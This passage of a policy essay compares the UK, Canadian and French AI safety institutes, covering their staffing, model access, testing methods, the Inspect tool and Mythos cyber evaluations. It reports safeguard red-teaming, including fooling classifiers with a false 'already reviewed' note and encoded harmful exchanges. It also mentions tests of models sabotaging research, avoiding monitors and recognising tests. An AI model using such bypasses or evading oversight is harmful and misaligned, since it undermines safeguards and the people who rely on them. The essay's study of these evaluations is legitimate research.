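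AISI instead offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and contact with ministers. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he also joined because coordination between developers, governments and the public was important and too few people were working on it. Xander Davies, an American who leads AISI's attacks on model safeguards, came after studying at Harvard and passed up a technology job in San Francisco. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts this recruitment among AISI's main successes.

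The hiring rules helped too. The AI Security Institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Applicants take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, without the rigid answer formats that the civil service often uses. Security vetting is less flexible. The middle level of clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, but a newly arrived American may have to wait before working on the most secret material.

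There seems to be no public count of how many AISI staff have left for companies, but the institute's leadership has changed a good deal. Irving left to start a non-profit alignment organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, for family reasons, and remains an adviser. Gal is also a former research director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, who helped set up AISI, became its director in August. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

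Matt Clifford, the architect of the British government's AI strategy, took a job at the frontier developer Anthropic in 2026. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he then resigned as chair of ARIA, a public research funder, after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest. Such moves give a company someone who knows how officials think, and the government has no way to get something equal in return.

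AISI is designed for short stays, so turnover is not necessarily a sign of failure. If technical staff stayed for two years on average, AISI would have to replace about fifty of them every year. It could probably do this while its reputation was high and its access to models was secure. If either weakened, the same pay would attract far fewer people.

### Foreign laboratories at home

American companies opened research offices in London, Paris, Toronto and Montreal largely to hire people whom local universities had trained. Critics say these offices draw researchers away from universities. A professor who joins one full-time stops supervising students, and a doctoral student who would have become a lecturer instead does work that the company may keep secret. The parent company can also close the office. DeepMind opened one in Edmonton in 2017, under Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick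 Pilarski of the University of Alberta, and closed it less than six years later.

Defenders reply that many of these people would otherwise have gone to California. The Edmonton case partly supports them, since all three of its leaders are still professors at the University of Alberta, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in May 2026. Hugo Larochelle ran Google's AI laboratory in Montreal before becoming scientific director of Mila. In France, Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. The Cour des comptes considers it a success that France hosts more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country.

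The disagreement is about what each person would have done if the office had not existed. The country gains when an office hires someone who was about to leave for San Francisco, but its universities lose when the office hires someone who was about to accept a lectureship. Offices surely make both kinds of hire, and migration data cannot separate them, because a move from a university to a company in the same city crosses no border. Joint appointments reduce the conflict, since a professor who spends half the week at a company can still supervise students.

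The British evidence suggests that DeepMind's presence in London has helped safety research. AISI could recruit from DeepMind's staff there, as it did with Irving, while Canada's safety institute has drawn mainly on academics. AISI might still have hired well without DeepMind, since it recruited Leung from OpenAI and Davies from Harvard, but hiring would probably have taken longer.

The claim that researchers carry safety ideas into the companies has weaker support. Geoffrey Hinton worked part-time for Google for a decade and resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests that the job had constrained him. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most worthwhile technical safety research was best done inside a developer, a view he calls a "bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some work does need a company's computing power or full access to a model's internals,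 but Irving thinks that this advantage, together with company culture and some groupthink, confines the companies' safety teams to a fairly narrow range of strategies. This is one person's view, and Irving now runs an independent organisation, but he is also admitting that he was wrong. His account suggests that researchers who join a company may absorb its view of the problem at least as much as they change it.

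### Safety work for a foreign developer

If a student takes a publicly funded doctorate in Montreal and then joins an alignment team in San Francisco, Canada loses the taxes the researcher would have paid and the teaching they might have done. Canadians may get a safer model in return, but only if the company would otherwise have hired someone less able, and a researcher trained in Australia would have benefited them just as much. Good safety researchers are scarce, so there is probably some gain, but it is shared by every country that uses the model, while Canada pays for all of the training.

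Even a very senior researcher may not be able to make the change last. Ilya Sutskever, who took a doctorate at Toronto, became OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2023 he helped set up a team there to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left. There is little reason to credit Canadian policy with the promise, and Canada had no way to enforce it.

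A government also gains little leverage from having researchers trained in its country work for AI companies abroad. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from passing on what they know about unreleased models. The US order on Mythos made no exception for countries whose universities had trained Anthropic's staff.

The country gains most when the researcher comes back. Duvenaud took a long sabbatical at Anthropic, where he led a team that built tests for dangerous behaviour in models. He then returned to Toronto, where his students can learn from someone who has seen how a frontier developer works. Universities can encourage such returns by holding a post open during a long leave, and keeping a Canadian chair open for two years would cost less than a quarter of a million dollars. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is another possible employer for returning safety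 researchers.

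## How the UK tests frontier models

AISI tests advanced AI models, often before they are released, and reports its findings to the developers and the British government. Testing by an outside body before release, called *pre-deployment testing*, gives developers a chance to fix flaws before the public gets the model.

### From taskforce to security institute

AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after general-purpose models that other companies can adapt for their own products. That November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made it a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute.

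Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. His stated reason was that the institute should concentrate on crime and national security. Its concerns would include AI that helps people build chemical or biological weapons, break into computers, commit fraud or produce images of child abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. Many people also took the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration, which disliked the language of AI safety. Both explanations may be true. Days before the announcement, the United Kingdom had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris.

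The institute kept much of its testing work when it was renamed. It had worked on cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start, and it still studies whether people could lose control of AI systems.

### How AISI gets access

In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Nobody had defined "early", and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test a model before release. That summer Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By the end of the year the institute and its American counterpart had published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

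Access still depends on the companies' consent. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test capabilities and safeguards. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do and is not normally legally binding. The two sides must still settle many details for each model, including when testers get it and how long they have. A general promise does not guarantee testing before release. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had seen it.

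Companies still have reasons to agree. AISI can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private contractor would struggle to obtain. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Developers also get some free work from scarce specialists and can tell customers that a government has examined their models.

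AISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI usually gets access to an open-weight model at the same time as everyone else, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. A safeguard that AISI helps strengthen on a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only about half a year, after which someone could get similar help from an open-weight model with no effective safeguards.

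### What happens in a test

The testers usually work with the model on the developer's servers. Ordinary customer access would be enough for only some tests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could have written a good one. Developers therefore sometimes supply a version with some safeguards removed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described giving AISI such versions, along with unpublished information about how their safeguards worked. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for danger.

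AISI measures capabilities with tasks of increasing realism. The simplest are questions that experts write and keep private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Harder tasks let the model act as an agent, running commands and correcting its mistakes over many steps. AISI uses human subjects to test for some risks. For example, it may give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare the laboratory plans they write.

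A model's score can depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with a budget of 100 million tokens can try many more approaches than one with 2 million. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or only that the testers stopped it too soon. Good testers therefore also spend a lot of time finding the tools and instructions that help a model do its best. This is hard in the short time between a model's completion and its release, and the joint reports of 2024 warned that more time might have produced further findings.

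To test safeguards, AISI's staff try to make the protected model give help that it should refuse. The most valuable result is a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on nearly every forbidden request. They count the hours of expert work needed to find one, which gives a rough idea of who else could do it.

AISI also tests how models behave when they have a chance to act against their instructions, for instance by sabotaging research or avoiding a monitor. AISI reported in December 2026 that models often recognise when they are being tested, which is making these results harder to interpret.

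The developer gets the detailed findings. When AISI tests safeguards, it often reports an attack, the developer changes the system, and AISI tries again. Other parts of the British government, and sometimes allied governments, may get a summary, and the public gets much less. AISI's first results, published in May 2024, referred to the five tested models as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them. AISI now names models in many of its posts, and developers include some of its findings in the documents that accompany a release. There are good reasons to keep the details of a working attack secret, but outsiders cannot tell how much AISI withholds for that reason and how much it withholds because a company asked it to.

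AISI does not certify any model as safe. Parliament has not given it the power to demand access to a model or delay a release, so a developer can release a model even if AISI's report raises concerns.

### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, a program it wrote and has made freely available since May 2024. An Inspect test begins with a set of tasks, each with a correct answer or some other condition for success. A solver controls how the model works on them, such as whether it answers at once or can spend several hours using a web browser and a command line. A scorer then marks the result. For dangerous tasks, Inspect can confine the model to a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment from which it should not be able to reach real systems. Inspect also keeps a full log, so researchers can check whether a model failed at the task or crashed because a tool was missing.

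Laboratories that use Inspect can share their exact test set-ups, which makes results easier to compare because two laboratories can get very different scores from the same model if one lets it use more tokens or better tools. AISI, the Vector Institute and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact also maintain a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect.

Inspect's users include Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR had built a rival program, Vivaria, but moved its work to Inspect, which is good evidence of Inspect's influence. Researchers would have managed without AISI, because other free programs for testing models existed before 2024, but they would probably have spent more time writing software, and their results would have been harder to reproduce. Inspect is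 also less exposed to politics than most of AISI's work, because anyone with a copy can keep using it even if AISI loses access to new models.

### Claude Mythos and the pace of cyber capability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was too good at hacking for general release. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* let outsiders check part of that claim. The institute used two types of test.

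In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these challenges by the skill a person would need to complete them. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to move between machines without losing track of the plan. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's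 performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might get further.

The network was also an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Kendall's statement that AISI had verified Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability was therefore somewhat too strong. Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never really reached the industrial part.

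The results were out of date within weeks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version of Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. The successes on "Cooling Tower" are better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

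Outside opinion on Mythos was divided. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out the sceptics' case that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. From the public evidence, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was well ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. AISI's tests measure a model's ability to attack a prepared target. The resulting damage depends on defenders and on who gets the model, and tests on a simulated network without defenders provide little evidence about either.

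AISI also tracks how quickly models improve by estimating their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete reliably, measured by how long it takes a human expert. Models must succeed in 80 per cent of attempts with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though two models were too few to establish a faster one. The token limit keeps the measure consistent over time, but it is a fortieth of what AISI allowed in its network simulations, so the horizons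 themselves probably understate what a determined attacker could get from a model.

### From biology to persuasion

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together the results of two years of these tests. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. In biology, people without expert training were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with an AI model and the internet as with the internet alone. Carrying out such a plan would still require laboratory equipment, materials and practical skill.

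AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but some took much longer than others. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to defeat would stop many casual users but not a hostile state.

Persuasion is harder to test because the result depends on the people who talk to the model. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers at AISI and several universities had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They measured each person's opinion before and after, and varied the model's size, training and instructions. Further training in persuasion increased the models' effect on opinion by up to 51 per cent, and changes to the instructions increased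 it by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its statements less accurate.

Survey answers may overstate how much the chatbot persuaded people, since agreeing with it has no consequences. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters' attention, which may be harder than persuading them.

These results help a government decide which risks to prepare for. They help a developer less than a working jailbreak would, because a model that argues well has no simple fix.

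### What developers have changed

Two posts from September 2025 are the best public record of fixes that followed AISI's findings. In one, Anthropic described how testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked the company's *classifiers*, smaller models that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. The testers could get past an early version by adding a false note to a request, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also devised a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers missed. Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

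OpenAI's post covered its protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. AISI's team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The company said some led to engineering changes, and others to better training of its classifiers or changes in how it enforced its policies.

Both companies stood to gain from appearing cooperative, but they also admitted that their safeguards had failed, and they described specific faults and repairs. AISI very likely (perhaps 90 per cent) changed the details of safeguards at both companies.

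It is less certain how much difference AISI's testing made. Anthropic did not separate AISI's discoveries from those of the American testers. OpenAI reported that the American body had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, so AISI was not the only government tester able to find serious problems. Both companies also employ their own testers and contractors, who would surely have found some of the flaws later, and outsiders would have found others after release. AISI's main contribution was probably to find flaws before many users could exploit them. The long rise in the time needed for a jailbreak fits this account, although the companies had also been investing heavily in safeguards.

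There is no comparable public case of a developer cancelling or postponing a release because of AISI. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart reported that publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past the built-in safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. Anthropic was much more cautious with Mythos Preview, which it restricted, but it announced that decision before AISI published any results. AISI may have influenced the decision privately, but this can't be established without a record of what Anthropic had planned beforehand.

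### Who decides what AISI may test and publish

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to several important models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the institute, and that people in Britain feared such reviews would be left to the US government alone. Anthropic offered the model, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of American organisations.

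The explanation emerged two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all three of which the companies had launched on 22 September.

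Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5.1 to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". Both Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the White House request. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

The White House had asked for a delay, and AISI could use a model like any other customer once it was on general sale. But customers do not get versions without safeguards or confidential details of how the safeguards work, and by then other people can exploit any weaknesses AISI finds. The hold was temporary, and AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. The episode still undermined the idea that good work alone would keep AISI's access secure. AISI's tests were probably as good in September as they had been in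 April, but the US government had since asked the developers to wait, and Anthropic, at least, had complied.

A developer that admits testers can still try to control what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly endorsed "editorial independence".

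The talks concerned *embedded evaluation*, in which an outside team works inside the company and sees far more than it could through a connection to the model. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These worries are reasonable, since a description of how a company trains its models could be worth a great deal to a rival, but a reader may need that same description to judge the risk. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and safety information leads to arguments and redactions.

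Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves the reports of new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. AISI seems to have made no public comment. The people Reuters quoted were talking about outside evaluators in general, so their accounts do not show that AISI accepted the same terms. It may have been able to get better ones because it is a government body that can keep secrets and has no products to sell. But AISI also needs the companies' permission for its next test, which gives it a reason to avoid a dispute over the last one. A published agreement stating what a company may remove, and on what grounds, would let readers judge how independent the findings are.

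### Advising the prime minister

AISI also exists to inform its own government, and it needs nobody's consent to do so plainly. On 29 November 2026, its two directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They made it public the next day at Burnham's request.

The letter was mainly about AI that helps to build AI. Companies increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If the models could do all of this work, each generation might build a better one without people, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors' view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

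They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They might still work, but developers are building those systems without that evidence.

Burnham read out the directors' conclusion to a committee of MPs. The directors thought that, without a change of course, AI could improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it, but they described themselves as "highly uncertain". They gave no probability or date, and they described losing control of AI as a possibility rather than predicting it. The letter still deserves attention, because a government would want to prepare for an outcome this serious even if it were fairly unlikely.

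Some of the letter's evidence came from AISI's own measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the directors cited the shrinking doubling time for cyber tasks and told Burnham that the strongest models since February had improved faster still. AISI is less able to judge how close companies are to automating their research, because that work happens inside the companies and a tester who receives a finished model does not see how much of it an earlier model built. AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to the developers' methods, but the public cannot check what it has learned.

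The letter immediately affected what the British government said. Burnham repeated the letter's warning to the committee and called for an international agreement on AI, negotiated through the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and offered AISI's expertise to developers and other countries.

The letter cannot have been the only cause. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline that week, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Burnham had also been discussing the risks with AISI in the preceding days, so the letter may have put into writing what he had already heard. AISI probably made the government's position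 more specific and more credible, since the warning came from officials who test the models and do not sell them. Burnham has asked AISI to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

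## How Canada and France built safety bodies from existing institutions

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 as a small government office that relies on existing research bodies for most of the work. France launched its own in January 2025 and asked four existing bodies to follow a common plan under two parts of the central administration. Neither country copied the British design of a single institute with a large technical staff of its own, although AISI was already publishing test results by then.

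### Canada's office and its research partners

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. It leads on policy and deals with other countries' institutes. It has no regulatory authority, as Lowey notes, so it can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, describes the arrangement. Under a memorandum of understanding, the National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute had started thirteen of these when the note was written, including work on deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new tests for AI models.

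Researchers propose the rest of the work through the programme at CIFAR. The government funds the programme with a contribution agreement, a contract that sets what the money is for but lets CIFAR select the projects. Papernot directs the programme with Catherine Régis, who holds a research chair in health law at the Université de Montréal. The other nine members of its research council come from the three national AI institutes, the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR.

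The two arrangements suit different questions. A minister worried about forged videos before an election can ask the National Research Council for a tool to detect them, whereas a professor would have to be interested in the problem first. But professors can also study questions that no minister has raised and publish unwelcome findings. Lowey reports that CIFAR's programme will generally make its work public and open source. The drawback is that neither partner exists mainly to examine frontier models. The National Research Council also works in fields such as aircraft and vaccines, and most of CIFAR's grant holders also teach.

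There seems to be no public count of the institute's staff. The roughly 55 experts in CIFAR's programme are a poor substitute for permanent staff, because most have other jobs and none has to be available when a developer finishes a model.

The Logic reported at the launch that testing models was part of the institute's mandate, and the OECD lists the technical evaluation of advanced models as one of its three core activities. But its published work has so far leaned towards research and guidance. The largest evaluation that Davidson mentions among the CIFAR programme's results for 2025 is a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of eleven leading models. Such a study is useful to a hospital or a bank choosing a model, but less useful for finding a flaw before release if the models are already on sale.

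The institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, twenty months after it opened. The post advises evaluators on what information to share about their tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. This is a sensible subject for a small body, since readers can learn little from a score unless they know what limits and tools the testers chose. The institute had earlier contributed to joint tests with its foreign counterparts.

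### Which risks Canada chose to study

In February 2025, the CIFAR programme decided to put current and emerging risks ahead of threats to human survival. There was a good practical case for this. Researchers can use publicly available models to observe current harms and measure whether a remedy works. Studying whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer's research is much harder without access to that model. Régis and Papernot also argued that people will not adopt AI unless they think it is safe, which helped to justify the programme to a government that wanted faster adoption. They thought privacy mattered particularly in Canada because its public health system holds so much sensitive information. Papernot said that existing techniques could not adequately protect such data from general-purpose AI.

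The argument for studying loss of control early is that research takes years, and a government that waits until the risk looks imminent may have no experts to call on. Canada was also unusually well placed to start early. Bengio was leading the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that covers loss of control as well as present harms, and the programme was using the report to help choose its topics. Funding many small projects on deepfakes but none on oversight of advanced systems would have made poor use of his expertise.

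In practice the programme never fully excluded the more severe risks. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes the first ten grants, from June 2025. Bengio led one project, on the hidden reasons behind large language models' decisions. People will struggle to supervise a model that can hide why it acts, so this work bears on catastrophic risk as well as everyday reliability. Another project studied how to align AI systems with human values.

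The programme's stated aims then widened, and by January 2026 Davidson's summary listed "the loss of human control and oversight" among the malfunctions it was meant to guard against. The next month, CIFAR put money into an international alignment fund, including for a project by Bei Jiang that will apply the statistics of rare events to jailbreaks and other uncommon failures (CIFAR, 2026). The institute's page now also mentions systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight.

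All this came before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His accusation set off a worldwide argument about whether AI could kill everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, did not answer directly when asked about existential risk at a Montreal conference. "We take all the risks seriously," Solomon said, and pointed to the institute as evidence that Canada had already acted. The article attributes the institute's C$50 million to the June 2026 strategy, but it may well be the same C$50 million that the 2024 budget had promised.

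The alarm affected Canadian policy. On the day of the conference, Solomon announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. The largest new commitment to work on catastrophic risk therefore went to LawZero rather than to the institute. Over the following week, Solomon convened a meeting of ministers from like-minded countries, and Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that week that Solomon was discussing a new international body. There is no sign that the government changed the institute's mandate or the balance of its projects.

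Even before the alarm, some Canadian specialists thought the government's priorities were lopsided. *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l'IA?*, a national security forum published by the Réseau d'analyse stratégique in August 2026, observed that the new strategy discussed the economic benefits of adopting AI at length, and asked four experts about security. The strategy did contain some safety measures. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* lists renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada to support testing and certification, which would help buyers of ordinary AI products more than anyone examining an unreleased frontier model.

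### INESIA and its four members

Clara Chappaz, then the minister responsible for AI, inaugurated INESIA, the French institute, on 31 January 2025, ten days before world leaders met at the Paris summit. INESIA has no legal personality, as two Inria staff confirm in Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. One of its members or another part of the state therefore has to hire testers, buy computers and sign contracts with developers on its behalf.

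Two bodies lead INESIA. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and coordinates security policy across ministries. The enterprise directorate (DGE), in the economy ministry, promotes French business. LNE (2025), one of the four members, lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. These missions are broader than AISI's. Its regulatory work, for example, includes helping authorities apply European law to products that have little to do with frontier AI.

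LNE is France's national laboratory for testing and metrology, the science of measurement. Its job is to make sure that test results are comparable wherever the tests are performed. It has worked on AI for more than fifteen years and reports more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, image processing and robotics. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's thirty or so advanced models, because testing whether a robot recognises obstacles may take a well-defined set of images and a pass mark, while testing whether a general-purpose agent can take over a company network has no natural end point.

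ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, is part of the SGDSN and knows how attackers behave and how French networks fail. For the Paris summit, it ran a crisis exercise on cyberattacks involving AI systems and drew up an analysis of cyber risks to AI with Inria, LNE and PEReN. Nineteen countries co-signed the analysis, which ANSSI (2025) presents as an unprecedented international collaboration. In *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), ANSSI argued for weighing AI's risks together with its benefits for defenders. Most of this work concerns how to protect AI systems and the organisations that use them. ANSSI has less of a record on the separate problem of whether a model might pursue goals of its own.

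Inria supplies the research. As the state's programme agency for digital science, it also coordinates research across universities and other institutes. In September 2026 it launched a €13.5 million programme on AI evaluation to study the security and reliability of increasingly complex systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026).

PEReN, the least known of the four members, is a small team of data scientists who serve the state's regulators. When an authority suspects that a platform's algorithm breaks the rules, PEReN can build the tools to check. Its skills are close to what an AI evaluator needs, because it has experience examining systems whose owners are reluctant to explain them.

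Before INESIA existed, these bodies were already working together, and Inria had bilateral agreements with each of the others. LNE's *AI* (2024) describes one from May 2024, under which LNE and Inria would set up an "AI Evaluation" programme with its own evaluation centre. Inria launched a programme with the same name in September 2026. If it grew out of that agreement, it took 28 months from signature to launch, and the announcement of INESIA in between did not speed it up much.

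### What INESIA has published

INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, just over 22 months after its inauguration. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents this work as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI safety while France remains far behind the United States and China in building models. The UK's AISI published its first test results six months after it became a permanent institute and about a year after the British government announced its predecessor.

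The comparison is a little unfair to France, because INESIA's members publish under their own names. After a series of AI results in mathematics, ANSSI took only days to issue an opinion on what they meant for cryptography. ANSSI already employs cryptographers, so it didn't need anyone to coordinate the work. Producing joint work from all four members seems to have been slower.

Some joint work also takes place outside INESIA. In June 2025 ANSSI, PEReN and an Inria-led research project joined the data protection authority, CNIL, in launching PANAME, a project to test whether models leak personal data from their training. Under European privacy law, a company may need to know whether someone could extract a person's details from its model. CNIL (2026) found the existing research scattered and hard for small companies to use. Even published code needed considerable work before a company could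 run it, and there was no standard way to write the tests. PANAME fills a gap, but it involves three of INESIA's four members and one non-member, which raises the question of what INESIA adds to cooperation that these bodies can arrange themselves.

INESIA's findings have a short route to the president because the SGDSN prepares his defence councils, much as AISI's findings have a short route to the top of government in London. In October 2026 Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI, though these meetings are normally reserved for matters such as war and terrorism. In *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, Loupia (2026) points out that the rest of the system moves more slowly. French companies were still waiting for new cybersecurity duties nearly two years after the European deadline because the National Assembly had not debated the necessary law.

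### Access to frontier models

Neither body seems to have a published agreement for access to frontier models before release and, unlike AISI, neither had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Canadian institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Toronto developer Cohere to cooperate on safety research and testing, which gives the institute's staff practice with a commercial model that is not at the frontier.

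Canada is trying to learn more through the United Kingdom. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. They agreed to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says that sensitive reports can be shared through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

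Exchanges could help Canada more than a larger budget. A Canadian who spent six months on AISI's testing team would learn things they could not learn through a CIFAR grant. But "exploring" exchanges commits neither side to holding any, and AISI may be unable to share what developers tell it in confidence. The arrangement also depends on AISI's own access, which the White House interrupted weeks before the renewal.

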